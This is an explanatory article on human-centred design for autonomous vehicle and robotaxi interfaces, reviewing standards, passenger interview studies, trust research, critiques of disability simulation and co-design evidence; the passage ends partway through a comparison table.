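# Human-centred design of autonomous vehicle interfaces

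## Human-centred design and the interfaces of driverless cars

In human-centred design, designers study the people who will use a product, involve them throughout its development, and revise the design after testing it with them. The approach took shape in the design of office computers in the 1970s and 1980s. Designers have since applied it to websites, phones and vending machines, and now to driverless cars.

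An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself within set conditions, with no human driver responsible for it. A robotaxi is an AV that carries paying passengers on request. Its interface is everything through which people and the vehicle communicate: the screens, sounds and buttons in the cabin, the phone app, the remote support agent on a call, and the lights or displays that face the street. In an ordinary taxi, most of that communication goes through the driver, who can improvise. Without a driver, designers have to decide in advance what passengers will want to know, when, and how to tell them. Researchers have tested many AV interfaces on passengers and pedestrians, but finding out whether designing with users made any of them better takes a different kind of study.

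### The standard and its cycle

The usual reference for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, part of the *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO published the current edition in 2019 and confirmed it in 2025. The standard defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics. ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a design also affects people who never use the product, though it acknowledges that the two terms are often used as synonyms. The broader term suits driverless cars because they also affect people outside the car, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of a robotaxi.

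Human-centred design has six principles. Designers should start from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments, involve users throughout, and base design decisions on evaluation with users. They should also repeat the process, consider the whole user experience, and work in teams that span several disciplines.

Human-centred design involves four activities. A team first describes the context of use, which covers the users, their goals, their resources and their surroundings. For a robotaxi, that might include a woman with two suitcases outside a station on a rainy night. The team then writes requirements, for instance that she can pick out her own car from a row of identical ones.

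Hentati, Jackson and Moldovan argue in *Human-Centered Design approach for Connected, Cooperative, and Automated Mobility* that many guidelines for car interfaces are too vague to check, such as the advice to communicate changes "timely and effectively". They contrast this with a testable rule that a lane-keeping system must announce its switch to stand-by within 0.5 seconds of losing the lane markings.

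In the third activity, the team produces design solutions. These can start very rough, since ISO counts a sketch as a prototype. In the fourth, the team evaluates the designs against the requirements and, if it finds problems, returns to the earlier activity that caused them.

*Designing for usability* (Gould and Lewis, 1985) already contained much of this. It set out three principles for computer systems: an early and continual focus on users, empirical measurement of usage, and iterative design, in which a team repeatedly modifies and tests a system. Gould and Lewis were arguing against designers who hoped to get a system right the first time or to rely on written guidelines.

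### Four ideas that come apart

People often talk about empathy, user involvement, iteration and accessibility as if they arrived together. They don't have to.

Empathy here means a designer's understanding of a user's situation, gained through research. ISO does not define the word, and the closest term in the standard is the "explicit understanding" of the first principle. Giving a car a caring voice does not require empathy in this sense, since designers can record one without ever meeting a passenger.

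User involvement means that users take an active part, and ISO accepts three forms: participating in design, supplying data, and evaluating solutions. Only participation in design counts as co-design, in which users help to generate or choose ideas. A team can also understand users to some extent without involving them. Hentati and colleagues describe CERTAIN, a European project on car interfaces that starts with a literature review and uses it to create personas, which are fictional typical users. The project's user interviews had not yet begun when they wrote.

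Iteration means repeatedly revising a design, which does not necessarily involve users. Engineers can rework a door-unlocking screen thirty times, testing each version only on one another, and end up with a screen that suits engineers.

The accessibility of an AV is the degree to which disabled people can complete the whole trip, from request to exit, without help that others do not need. ISO defines accessibility more broadly, as use by people with the widest range of needs, characteristics and capabilities. A team can involve users and test every prototype with them, yet still produce a car that a blind passenger cannot use, for example if it recruits those users only through a smartphone advert that screen readers cannot read. ISO asks that the people involved reflect the range of intended users, but Hentati and colleagues note that studies validating in-car interfaces have relied mostly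 on young men.

### What a driver does besides driving

Knightley and Avis (2024) wrote *Automated Passenger Services* for the UK's Department for Transport to list everything that drivers of buses, coaches and private hire cars do for passengers apart from driving. They identified 66 roles through a literature search and two roundtables and ten interviews with operators, accessibility organisations and others. Many of the roles are small, such as noticing that someone cannot find the car, telling passengers about delays, and deterring bad behaviour just by being there.

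Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, approach the same ground from the passenger's side. They divide a robotaxi trip into hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off, with a different mix of interfaces at each stage. Put together, the two accounts suggest roughly this handover:

| What the driver does | What has to take over |
|---|---|
| Is easy to find at the kerb | Phone app with a live map and vehicle number; lights on the car |
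| Checks that this is the right passenger | Unlocking by app, Bluetooth or digits of a phone number |
| Confirms the destination | App at booking; route on the in-car screen; a start command from the rider |
| Explains a stop or a delay | Screen and voice; remote support if the rider calls |
| Answers questions, hears complaints | Voice assistant or remote support |
| Waves a pedestrian across | External lights, displays or sounds |
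| Warns about traffic before the door opens | Screen and voice at drop-off |
| Helps with a bag | No interface; a person, or possibly a machine |

Knightley and Avis rated how feasible it would be to perform each of 66 roles without staff on board. They judged that technology could take over 24 with relative ease and another 21 with more work, while 15 would be hard and six could not be done at the time. Recognising that a passenger may need help with crutches is in the easy group, because the passenger can enter the need in an app. Helping that passenger into the seat and stowing the crutches is among the six. An interface can therefore communicate a need without doing anything to meet it. As the researchers point out, the ratings are their own judgement. They cover only technical feasibility, not cost or whether the public would accept the substitutes.

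*Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) says that published system designs for driverless vehicles mainly automated the driving and left out the supporting tasks of someone travelling with the passenger.

*eHMI* (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on external human-machine interfaces (eHMI), which communicate with people outside the car. Pedestrians commonly look for eye contact with a driver before they step out, and drivers respond with gestures. Proposed replacements include text or icons on a display, strips of LED lights, and a screen showing the car's speed. A concept car from the Swedish company Semcon displays a smile on its front grille when it is going to yield. Most of these signals go only from the car to the pedestrian. Pedestrians' own gestures were too subtle and ambiguous for the sensors of the time, so designers left interpreting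 them for later.

### Cars that a person must supervise

Most cars that people describe as self-driving are not AVs in the sense used here. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels of automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels depend on the role a person is supposed to play, not on what the person actually does, so someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

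Up to Level 2 the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) states, "You must constantly supervise these support features." At Level 3 the system drives in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. Level 4 vehicles need no human driver but work only in limited areas or conditions, and Deng and He place the leading robotaxis at this level. Level 5 vehicles would work everywhere. The cars consumers can buy offer driver assistance and partial automation, which support an attentive driver but do not replace one, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

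The interface of a driver-supervised car has to keep the driver alert and make clear who is in charge. A robotaxi passenger is never in charge of the driving, so a warning that works well for a supervising driver may be useless or alarming to the passenger. Applying research results from one kind of car to the other therefore requires separate justification.

### Trust, calibrated trust and acceptance

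In this field, trust means willingness to rely on the vehicle in a risky situation. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. A typical item might be "I would rely on this car to take me across a busy junction", which riders rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The trust score is a rider's average rating across several such items.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the vehicle is. Researchers cannot measure it with a questionnaire alone, because they also need data on the vehicle's reliability. For example, riders in a well-proven robotaxi and riders in a prototype that gets stuck on every tenth trip might both rate their trust at 6 out of 7 on average, but the second group trusts its vehicle too much.

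A rise in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the vehicle too little to begin with. Hentati and colleagues note that people who trust too little avoid systems that could have helped them. In a driver-supervised car, over-trust leads drivers to take their eyes off the road. A robotaxi passenger doesn't need to watch the road but can still over-trust the car, for example by opening the door into a cycle lane because the car has unlocked it, or by not calling for help when something is plainly wrong. Pedestrians can also over-trust the car if they assume that a glowing light strip guarantees that the car will stop.

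A more effective interface can also earn less trust. Hentati and colleagues cite work on collision warnings for drivers in which repeated, staged alerts brought objective gains, but more frequent reminders could lower trust and satisfaction. A design team trying only to raise trust scores would have removed those reminders. Hentati and colleagues instead favour an interface that lets people see what the vehicle senses and anticipate what it will do, so that their trust can rise or fall when it should.

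Acceptance is willingness to use AVs, either stated in a survey or shown by actual use. The two can have different causes. One Chinese study that Deng and He summarise linked the intention to ride to expected performance, enjoyment and value for money, and actual use to expected effort and social influence. Acceptance can also depend on things unrelated to any interface, such as price, so a rider may accept the car without much trusting it. Low fares were a main reason for a first ride among Deng and He's own interviewees, one of whom paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that would have cost about 30 by taxi.

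### Testing an interface and testing a method

In a hypothetical study, a team interviews ten robotaxi riders, and several say they hate not knowing why the car has stopped. The team builds a screen that gives the reason for each stop, then has one new group ride with the screen and another with a blank display. Riders rate how informed they feel on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.1 with the screen and 2.9 with the blank display.

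The comparison is a reasonable test of the interface, and it shows that riders felt better informed with this screen than with nothing. It provides very little evidence about the value of the interviews, because almost any competent screen would beat a blank one, and the team might have thought of explaining stops without them. The study did not include a screen built by a second team from published guidelines and common sense. If such a screen had scored 5.0, the interviews would account for a difference of 0.1, not 2.2.

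*Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* (Cockton, 2008) re-examines IBM's voicemail system, the showcase project in the 1985 paper that set out the principles. Cockton objects that the principles emerged during the project and so could not have guided it from the start. The designers added a reminder for messages awaiting action after a user suggested it during testing, but Cockton argues that basic knowledge of human memory could have led them to it earlier. He may be too confident, since such a feature is easy to think of 23 years later, but he is right to compare a team that talks to users with a capable team that doesn't.

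A test of human-centred design would give the same brief to several teams, let only some of them work with users, and have new riders judge all the screens without knowing which teams had done so. Each side would need more than one team, because the better designers might happen to be on one side. The teams without users should also get the hours and money that the others spent on interviews, because otherwise any difference riders notice may come only from the extra work. In a smaller version, a team would trace one feature to its interviews and test the screen with and without it. This would show whether the feature is worth having, but not whether the team needed interviews to find it.

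## Interviews and rides with passengers

Designers can learn about robotaxi passengers by asking them about past rides, riding along with them, or taking rides themselves. Researchers commonly ask about past rides in semi-structured interviews, working from a prepared list of topics but changing the order and following up on whatever the interviewee raises. Because interviewees forget a lot, researchers also ride along and have passengers think aloud, or ask them to keep a diary, to record reactions as they happen. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) describes a Korean field test in which researchers interviewed riders using a video of their trip. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), researchers held discussions with blind and low-vision passengers before, during and after a ride.

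Researchers can also study their own experience, a method called autoethnography. They ride as passengers, record what happened and how it felt, and analyse those notes much as they would an interview.

### From recruitment to themes

Deng and He combined interviews with autoethnography. They recruited people who had taken a robotaxi in the past six months, using advertisements on the Chinese social media platforms Rednote and WeChat and referrals from participants (snowball sampling). Before each interview they asked for screenshots or trip records as proof of the ride. After about 15 interviews they were hearing nothing new, a point researchers call saturation, so they interviewed three more people to check and then stopped. The 18 interviews took place by voice call in October and November 2025 and lasted 56 minutes on average.

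Deng and He first asked about ordinary taxis, then about motives, benefits, safety, privacy and trust. They then took each person through a trip, from hailing to drop-off, and asked at every stage what the person had done, what had gone wrong, and what change would have helped. Going stage by stage helps people remember details, such as how they found the car, that they might not mention if asked about the app in general.

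The two researchers labelled what people said in the transcripts with short codes, such as "limited flexibility in pick-up point". They coded half the transcripts independently, compared their lists, settled their differences through discussion, and grouped related codes into themes. They did not calculate how often they had agreed, because the codes kept changing as they talked. Researchers often work this way, but it means readers cannot judge whether another pair would have arrived at the same themes.

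Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves in three cities between October 2025 and January 2026. Sixteen of their 18 interviewees had used Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, and the researchers wanted to try its competitors too. They rode by day and night, in rain and sun, and in light and heavy traffic. For each ride they noted the circumstances, recorded voice memos or took photographs on the way, and afterwards wrote a longer account of what had surprised or unsettled them.

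These rides let Deng and He check the interviews. One interviewee said that the car would not start until she had buckled up, but one of the researchers noted in a voice memo that a robotaxi had set off before the belt was fastened. Several interviewees thought robotaxis were cleaner than ordinary taxis, but the researchers found rubbish and bad smells in some. Another interviewee believed that the cabin camera worked only during calls and recorded nothing. Deng and He kept this mistake in their findings because other riders may believe the same. The diaries are not fully independent of the interviews, because Deng and He had already identified the interview themes when they coded them.

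### What riders liked and disliked

Many of the advantages that riders described came from not having a driver. They could open a window or choose the music without asking anyone. A woman who had got into arguments with taxi drivers late at night felt safer with nobody at the wheel. Riders knew that cameras were recording them but minded this less than having a stranger in the front seat. Deng and He describe the cabin as a semi-private space. Riders also liked being able to see the route and not having a driver ask for extra money.

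Many complaints were about how the car drove and where it stopped. One rider had seen a robotaxi stand still for more than 30 minutes. Another rider's robotaxi met a second one at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes while the screen kept showing that there was a car ahead. Many services stop only at fixed points, which riders called "invisible bus stops", and one rider described walking up to 20 minutes to reach one. A passenger who could choose any point picked one on the map and got out with traffic passing close by, beside 200 metres of guardrail that the app did not show.

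Riders also lacked information. The app gave no waiting time before a car accepted the booking. One dashboard displayed "sensor lost", which the passenger did not understand. She said it could have been scary if she had been more nervous.

In the most alarming episode, one researcher's robotaxi began to drive abnormally slowly. She panicked and wanted to get out but could not see an emergency button. Eventually she found a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong. She and her colleague then inspected the safety features of the cars they rode in. According to one safety video, passengers should press a door-release button in an emergency, but according to the sign on the door they should pull the handle twice.

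### From themes to requirements

Deng and He turned their findings into a framework with proposals for each phase of the trip:

| Phase | What riders met | What Deng and He propose |
|---|---|---|
| Hailing | Unknown waits, late cars, no safety briefing | Show available cars, expected wait, price, vehicle condition and emergency procedures; let riders set up the cabin while they wait |
| Pick-up | Cars that stop in the wrong place or leave after a short wait | Find the rider by Bluetooth and camera; let the rider adjust the place and waiting time; help with luggage; alert blind riders by sound or vibration |
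| Travelling | Unexplained stops and braking, hidden emergency controls | Give the reason for an action and its likely duration; fit physical controls; offer driving styles, entertainment and an AI companion |
| Drop-off | Stops in awkward places, ratings with no visible effect | Accept requests such as "stop nearby"; let riders see what happens to their feedback |

Support for these proposals varies a lot. Many interviewees wanted explanations of what the car was doing, but the detailed idea of a companion with an adjustable personality came from one woman. The alerts for blind riders rest on earlier research, because the interview evidence Deng and He cite is a complaint about luggage. All 18 interviewees were aged 19 to 29, all had ridden in China, and 14 had studied beyond high school. The recruitment rule also excluded people who had given up while booking or refused to get in. Saturation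 therefore means only that young riders like these had little more to add. An older rider with limited mobility might have raised something new.

Most of the proposals are still too vague to test. A requirement in the sense of the ISO standard might be that the car must announce the reason for an unplanned stop and the expected wait within ten seconds of stopping. The interviews support the announcement but not the ten-second limit, which would need another source. Deng and He did not build or test an interface, and they call their framework an initial set of priorities. It belongs to the early part of the design cycle, so it cannot show that using it leads to a better robotaxi.

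Interviews are good for learning what riders need and why. One man wanted a faster driving mode for when he was late. A woman preferred not to choose the speed because she feared being blamed for a crash. A questionnaire asking whether riders want to choose a driving style would have recorded a yes and a no, but not her reason. Designers also learn the riders' own vocabulary from interviews, which matters because a message such as "sensor lost" may be clear to an engineer but not to a rider.

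Interviews do not show how common a need is. One of 18 interviewees asked for a companion, but this does not mean that about 6% of riders want one, because the 18 were volunteers and the others may never have thought of it. Interviews also cannot establish that meeting a need would raise trust. A woman who said an explanation would make her feel better was predicting her reaction to a message she had never heard. Some interviewees trusted robotaxis for reasons no interface controls, for example because the government had allowed the cars on the road or because they had not heard of any accidents.

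### Imagined rides and real ones

Until companies opened driverless services to the public in the early 2020s, researchers generally had to either ask people to imagine a ride or stage one themselves. The Korean researchers staged theirs because the country had no law allowing self-driving cars on ordinary roads. JD Power (2024), an American consumer research firm, found that 76% of people who had taken a robotaxi were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of the general population who had not. The ride may account for only part of that gap, since confident people are more likely to take a first ride.

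Deng and He summarise two earlier studies of what people imagined they would want from an autonomous car. In one, 12 people with a background in the car industry asked for explanations of the car's decisions. In the other, nine participants in a staged ride asked for trip information, voice control and an easy way out. Real riders asked for all of these too.

Real riders could also report how the car behaves and how the service around it works. People rarely imagine a car that yields so much that it fails to turn, or one that drives past them because they are standing in the wrong place. Staged rides with a hidden human driver also miss the excessive yielding, because the driver will edge into traffic as people do. *Who Moves with the Robotaxi*, an analysis of online comments, similarly found that passengers wrote warmly about the ride itself, but that access rules, service boundaries and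 the journey to and from the car kept them from using robotaxis routinely.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, recorded passengers' first reactions during the ride, including details that people rarely remember months later. Thirty people who had never used a robotaxi rode for about 40 minutes through the Chinese city of Guangzhou with no safety driver, thinking aloud and rating their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes. Trust went up and down for 16 riders, rose for 11, fell for one and stayed constant for two. Trust rose when the car drove smoothly and cautiously, or when the screen showed that the car had detected a small motorcycle, and fell after lane changes that riders could not make sense of. Sixteen riders commented on the screen, and more than half of their comments were negative. Some noticed that bicycles and much larger tricycles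 looked identical on it. One rider started watching the screen again as the traffic thickened.

Wang and colleagues' riders, who travelled in a real robotaxi on a real road, mostly approved of the cautious driving that annoyed many of Deng and He's interviewees. This was probably because they were under no time pressure. They rode outside rush hour on a route the researchers had chosen, and a few said they would not want such a cautious car when in a hurry. They also had two experimenters in the car and could not use their phones, so they were unlikely to find that a robotaxi can feel private.

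### Empathy and its critics

Designers hope that interviews and rides will give them empathy with passengers, because they would otherwise design for people like themselves. An engineer who knows where the emergency control is may never notice that a frightened passenger cannot find it. The researcher in the slow-moving robotaxi learned this in a few minutes. Separately, some of Deng and He's interviewees wanted the car itself to sound reassuring.

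Guides to human-centred design often treat empathy as the first step, and emphasise it more when the users are disabled. Designers may wear a blindfold or sit in a wheelchair to simulate a disability. Supporters argue that this makes accessibility guidelines feel relevant to people who have never needed them. *Empath-D* (2025) describes a virtual-reality tool that simulates impaired vision. Two app developers redesigned an app for people with glaucoma, once with written material and examples, and once with the tool as well. Both said that the tool helped them find the troublesome parts of the screen and judge how much to change them, since very large text forces people with glaucoma to scan more. This evidence is limited to two developers' opinions of their own work.

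Bennett and Rosner (2019), in *The Promise of Empathy*, argued that such exercises can push disabled people out of the design process. Bennett (2020), in *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design*, develops the argument using the example of a voting booth that the design firm IDEO helped redesign for Los Angeles County. The team visited a blind engineer who had written extensive reports on voting machines. The team's leader then put on a blindfold and tried to buy a train ticket and withdraw cash. IDEO's published account focused on the blindfold and did not name the engineer. Noel Runyan, a blind member of the committee advising on the booth, later said that he and others had to push repeatedly for a ballot box attached to the machine, so that people could vote without using their hands.

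Bennett objects that a designer's few minutes in a blindfold replace what blind people have learned over years. In such accounts, disabled people supply inspiration while others do the designing, as if nobody could be both disabled and a designer. Bennett worked mainly from public accounts, which may not match what happened in the room. The final voting booth had audio output, adjustable text and hands-free ballot casting. The case shows who received the credit, but it does not show that the blindfold made the booth worse.

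Experiments give a more direct reason for caution about blindness simulations. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, tested how these simulations affect people's judgement of blind people. Silverman (2017), in *Disability Simulations*, explains that a coin toss decided whether sighted students did simple tasks with or without a blindfold. About half of the blindfolded students then thought that blind people have trouble living independently, compared with about a third of the others. The blindfolded students also expected to take longer to adjust if they went blind themselves. They had judged life as a blind person by their first few minutes without sight.

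Nario-Redmond, Gospodinov and Cobb found a similar pattern with simulated deafness, dyslexia, low vision and wheelchair use in *Crip for a Day* (2017). Students felt more confused, embarrassed and helpless afterwards. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with them did not improve. Designers who feel this way might well misjudge what passengers need, despite meaning well. After stumbling towards a robotaxi in a blindfold, for example, a designer might decide that blind passengers need an escort, when an experienced cane user may only need the car to make a sound. This is a guess, because the students in these experiments rated people and were not asked to design anything.

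The trouble may be that people simulate a disability without being taught how to manage it. In a later pilot, Silverman and colleagues taught therapy students to transfer into a wheelchair and to make a sandwich with their weaker hand, using various aids. Afterwards, the students thought that people with such disabilities saw themselves as happier and healthier than the students had previously assumed. Even a well-taught simulation concentrates on the body. Silverman, who is blind, told CU Boulder that much of the disability she experiences comes from things like badly designed websites, which designers can fix.

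### Being with users

*ToPSen* (2025), a paper on blind and sighted programmers, sums up the alternative proposed by critics of simulation as a move from trying to "be like" disabled people to "being with" them. In *Building "Design Empathy" among HCI Students for People with Disabilities*, Motahar, Brown and colleagues (2023) read Bennett and Rosner as giving the same advice, asking designers to treat disabled users as companions. On this view, a designer's empathy is valuable if it leads to shared decisions. *AccessLens* (2024) notes a recent shift towards co-design, such as sighted and blind people designing building navigation together.

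Bennett interviewed four disabled people about things they had adapted for themselves, such as a back scratcher that one of them used to pull plastic containers off a high shelf. She and her colleagues then recreated these adaptations from shop-bought and found objects and took them to workshops, so that disabled activists, designers and technology developers could consider the interviewees' solutions as well as their problems. Liz Jackson, a disabled design activist, went further and founded a programme that places disabled creative people in leading New York design studios for three months, as she explains in an article published by Adobe.

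The robotaxi interviews only partly meet this standard. Deng and He asked every interviewee what should change at each stage of the trip, but decided themselves what went into the framework. Their proposals for the ride include karaoke, and an interviewee who would have preferred a visible emergency button had no say in which took priority.

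## Designing together with users

Robotaxi riders can answer interview questions, sketch the controls they want, or vote on which features should take priority, such as a visible emergency button or karaoke. Designers may describe any of these as involving users, but the riders' influence on the finished car would differ greatly from one method to another.

### From being asked to deciding

In *Older adults' participation and experiences in design thinking for AI-driven assistive technology*, Dharmansyah, Rahayuwati and colleagues (2026) reviewed projects in which older people helped to develop companion robots, fall detectors and similar devices, and sorted their involvement by how much say they had. They call involvement tokenistic if designers consult people for show and their input has no demonstrable effect. It is consultative if users' input informs decisions that the design team still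 controls. In genuine co-design, users share the authority to decide, and their influence on the product is documented.

This is a stricter standard than the usual meaning of co-design, in which users help to generate or choose ideas. Users may also do one without the other. For example, passengers might draw forty control panels in a workshop, and the designers might then build the one they had already planned. Or passengers might pick one of three finished panels without having drawn any of them. Workshops with blind participants and the advisory panels of robotaxi companies can give users more or less influence over the design, depending on who makes the final choice.

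Only three of the 15 projects in the review counted as genuine co-design. A fourth was moving towards it, and most of the others were consultative. In one tokenistic case, described as user-centred design, 15 older people in India tried out an exercise monitor that developers had already built. In the most thorough case, American researchers worked with groups of 17, 10 and 5 older people on a voice assistant, from the first interviews to trials at home.

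Older people mostly took part at the start, when designers wanted to understand their lives, and at the end, when there was something to test. They were seldom involved in coming up with ideas or building prototypes. Dharmansyah and colleagues cite an earlier review of 21 global health projects in which users also took part mostly in the early activities. Several of the devices were meant for people with dementia, who mostly evaluated the devices or had someone else speak for them.

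Sessions worked better when they took place in familiar surroundings and continued long enough for trust to develop. Jargon and one-off meetings hindered them. Dharmansyah and colleagues did not estimate whether deeper participation led to better devices, and many of the projects reported too little about how older people influenced the final design.

### What goes under the name "user-centred"

Similar gaps appear in research on AVs. *Fostering User Acceptance in Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Rampino and Caruso, 2024) presents a framework for designing interfaces for driverless shuttle buses. It relates 27 factors that may affect acceptance to nine events in a passenger's experience of the shuttle. The researchers revised it through four releases. They interviewed three academics, held an online focus group with ten design researchers, students and professionals, and ran a month-long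 workshop in which 30 students and designers used the framework to design for an existing French shuttle.

Yan and colleagues describe these activities as user research, which is accurate in the sense that designers are the people who will use a framework. However, they acknowledge that they did not directly involve the shuttles' end users, the passengers, in the testing. The workshop participants, all aged 20 to 27, built empathy by choosing a role and acting it out. This has much the same weakness as wearing a blindfold to simulate blindness, because a design student who plays an elderly passenger mostly learns what design students already believe about elderly passengers.

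After the workshop, all 30 participants filled in a questionnaire. They were generally satisfied, and none disagreed that the framework was a suitable way to improve acceptance. But they were rating a tool they had just spent a month with, and no passenger had seen the results. One member of the focus group had proposed comparing the framework with established design processes, which would have been closer to a test of the method.

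For *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023) interviewed 42 people about what would make them trust an AV as pedestrians. One wanted a smiling emoji on the front of the car, as if the car were a person. Another wanted a roadside device that could take control of a car and stop it if it had failed to spot someone. The team then developed three interfaces in five creativity sessions with researchers in automated mobility, not with the interviewees.

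One interface used light bands on the vehicle to display arrows, pedestrian symbols and other conventional road signs. The second was Alfy, an animated bus driver on the windscreen who spoke, saluted and changed the colour of his clothes. The third was a row of poles, five metres apart along the road, that had traffic lights and could stop connected vehicles. The last two clearly resemble the interviewees' emoji and roadside device. On the scale above, the process was consultative, because pedestrians supplied the needs and professionals decided how to meet them.

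In an online survey, 731 people in France watched videos of the three interfaces and imagined crossing the road in front of an AV, with and without them:

| Interface | Trust that the AV will stop (1–6) | Would cross away from a crossing (1–6) | Would like it in future (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.36 | 2.38 | not asked |
| Light bands | 3.88 | 2.71 | 6.76 |
| Animated driver | 4.00 | 2.82 | 6.46 |
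| Roadside poles | 4.05 | 2.34 (crossing on a red light) | 6.60 |

Trust was higher with each of the three interfaces than with none. With the poles, it was higher by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. As in the earlier example of the screen and the blank display, this comparison does not show what the interviews contributed, because all three interfaces were developed from them.

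The survey also gives a reason to be careful about asking people what they want. Participants reported more trust with the animated driver than with the light bands, but preferred the light bands. Both differences were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is detectable with 731 people but a poor basis for choosing a design. When the same people ranked the interfaces by trust, they put the animated driver last.

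More trust also had drawbacks. With the light bands or the animated driver, people were slightly more willing to cross away from a pedestrian crossing. In another video, a second car overtook the one that had stopped, and the interfaces flashed a red warning. Participants rated how much the warning would make them want to cross, and the averages were between 3.35 and 3.49. Bonneviot and colleagues conclude that people would on average cross despite the warning. That goes too far, since the averages are just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, but the warning was still poor because it left people undecided.

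*Information vs situation* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) describes a workshop at Uppsala University in Sweden where eleven people looked at pictures of a drive and at everything the car was processing, then used pens and sticky notes to lay out an interface on a flip chart. They did not agree on a single design. Some wanted little more than a satnav, with the car communicating explicitly only in an emergency. Others wanted to see at any moment what the car had detected and what it was about to do.

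Tanevska and colleagues examined this disagreement in an online experiment, showing 206 drivers two imagined trips with either the minimal or the detailed interface. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, their own car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, until a school came into view from behind some trees.

The two groups started out with similar trust. In the suburban scenario, people with the detailed interface trusted the car more only at the moment of the unexplained slowing. On the motorway, they trusted it more during and after the dangerous moment. The effects were small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person with the detailed interface had the higher average trust score on the motorway only about 17 percentage points more often than the other person. The detailed interface made almost no difference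 to how much of the driving people would leave to the car. Information mattered most once the car had done something odd, which fits what Deng and He's interviewees said about unexplained stops.

The cars in the experiment needed a driver to supervise them or at least be ready to take over, so the results may not apply to robotaxi passengers, who never have to. Participants also saw still images with a written story and had to imagine the rest. Like the French survey, the experiment cannot show whether the workshop led to a better design, because both interfaces came from the workshop. Some workshop participants had suggested letting drivers adjust the amount of information, but the experiment did not include that option.

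### Whether involvement pays in other fields

Researchers on office software and other information systems have debated user involvement for much longer than vehicle researchers have. Kujala (2002), in *User Studies*, reviewed the literature and found that early involvement improves user satisfaction and the quality of requirements, but may increase development time and cost. *User involvement*, the published version of that review, again reports the clearest benefits for satisfaction. Kujala also tried inexpensive early user studies in real product development and judged them useful even on a short schedule.

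The wider evidence on user involvement is mixed. In *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, Bano and Zowghi (2014) reviewed 87 empirical studies from 1980 to 2012. User involvement contributed to a system's success in 52 of them, did harm in 12, and had an unclear effect in 23. Two older reviews had found positive results in only 36% and 37% of studies, while a later meta-analysis of 82 studies found a positive effect overall. Bano and Zowghi warn that involvement can cause more problems than benefits if a team manages it badly. *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, a review of 28 studies, concludes that involvement matters to success despite mixed earlier findings.

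The counts depend on judgement. In their preliminary report, *User involvement in software development and system success*, Bano and Zowghi classified 59 of the 87 studies as positive, 7 as negative and 21 as uncertain. In the final version, they moved several out of the positive group. Counting studies this way also gives a small study the same weight as a large one.

Researchers disagree about user involvement partly because they define the terms differently. In some projects "users" are only the staff who will operate a system, and in others they include managers. "Involvement" can mean taking part in activities, or merely feeling that a system matters to one's work. Success often means that users are satisfied. Employees who helped to design a payroll system may like it partly because they helped, but almost all robotaxi passengers will have had no part in the design and can benefit only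 if the car itself is better.

It is also hard to tell whether involving users leads to better systems. Surveys of finished projects may link the two simply because well-run companies tend to both involve users and produce good systems. Finding out requires directly comparing designs that came from different processes.

### A comparison with a design from the literature

*A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues, 2026) came unusually close to such a comparison. Co-design workshops are expensive and therefore small, so the team, also at Uppsala, moved the process online. Over four rounds, 67 paid volunteers from 13 European countries designed ways for an AV to communicate with pedestrians. Most had never interacted with an AV, and the median session lasted 17 minutes.

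Each participant first imagined crossing at traffic lights as an AV approached, and said how they would like it to communicate with them. They then looked at a tree of ideas, which had four types of signal that researchers had already studied at the top: text, lights, projections on the road, and sound. The researchers showed only these basic elements because participants in pilot studies had mostly copied complete earlier designs when they saw them. Participants rated some of the existing ideas, then imagined a harder crossing in a crowded place without traffic lights, with prompts such as what should happen if two children stepped out from opposite sides in heavy rain. Finally, they drew and explained their own design.

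After each round, the researchers grouped similar sketches into concepts. An expert in automated driving rated every concept from 1 to 7 for effectiveness and for feasibility, and gave short reasons. The concepts and the feedback then went into the tree for the next participants to build on. The rounds had 26, 19, 15 and 7 participants. The researchers stopped when the last few contributions were minor variations rather than new types of signal.

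Of the 67 participants, 38 said they had built on ideas that earlier participants had added. After the expert commented on the concepts, some later participants moved from projected text to projected symbols. Unusual ideas included a robot driver that gets out of the bus to reassure people, vibrating crosswalks, and a "wall of light" that shows a pedestrian's silhouette rather than a recognisable image. But new types of signal became rare after the second round, and most participants in every round wanted lights.

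The researchers turned the results into two designs. One combined the visual ideas that participants had proposed most often. The other, which they called innovative, combined new ideas that the expert had rated highly. As a benchmark they joined two well-known elements from earlier research, a display with moving "eyes" and a light band. They then animated all three on a driverless bus:

| Moment | Most-proposed design | "Innovative" design | Benchmark |
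|---|---|---|---|
| The bus has detected the pedestrian | Pedestrian icon on a display | Green zone on the road turns towards the pedestrian | "Eyes" turn towards the pedestrian |
| The bus is giving way | Light band changes from cyan to green | Light band turns green | Cyan light band pulses |
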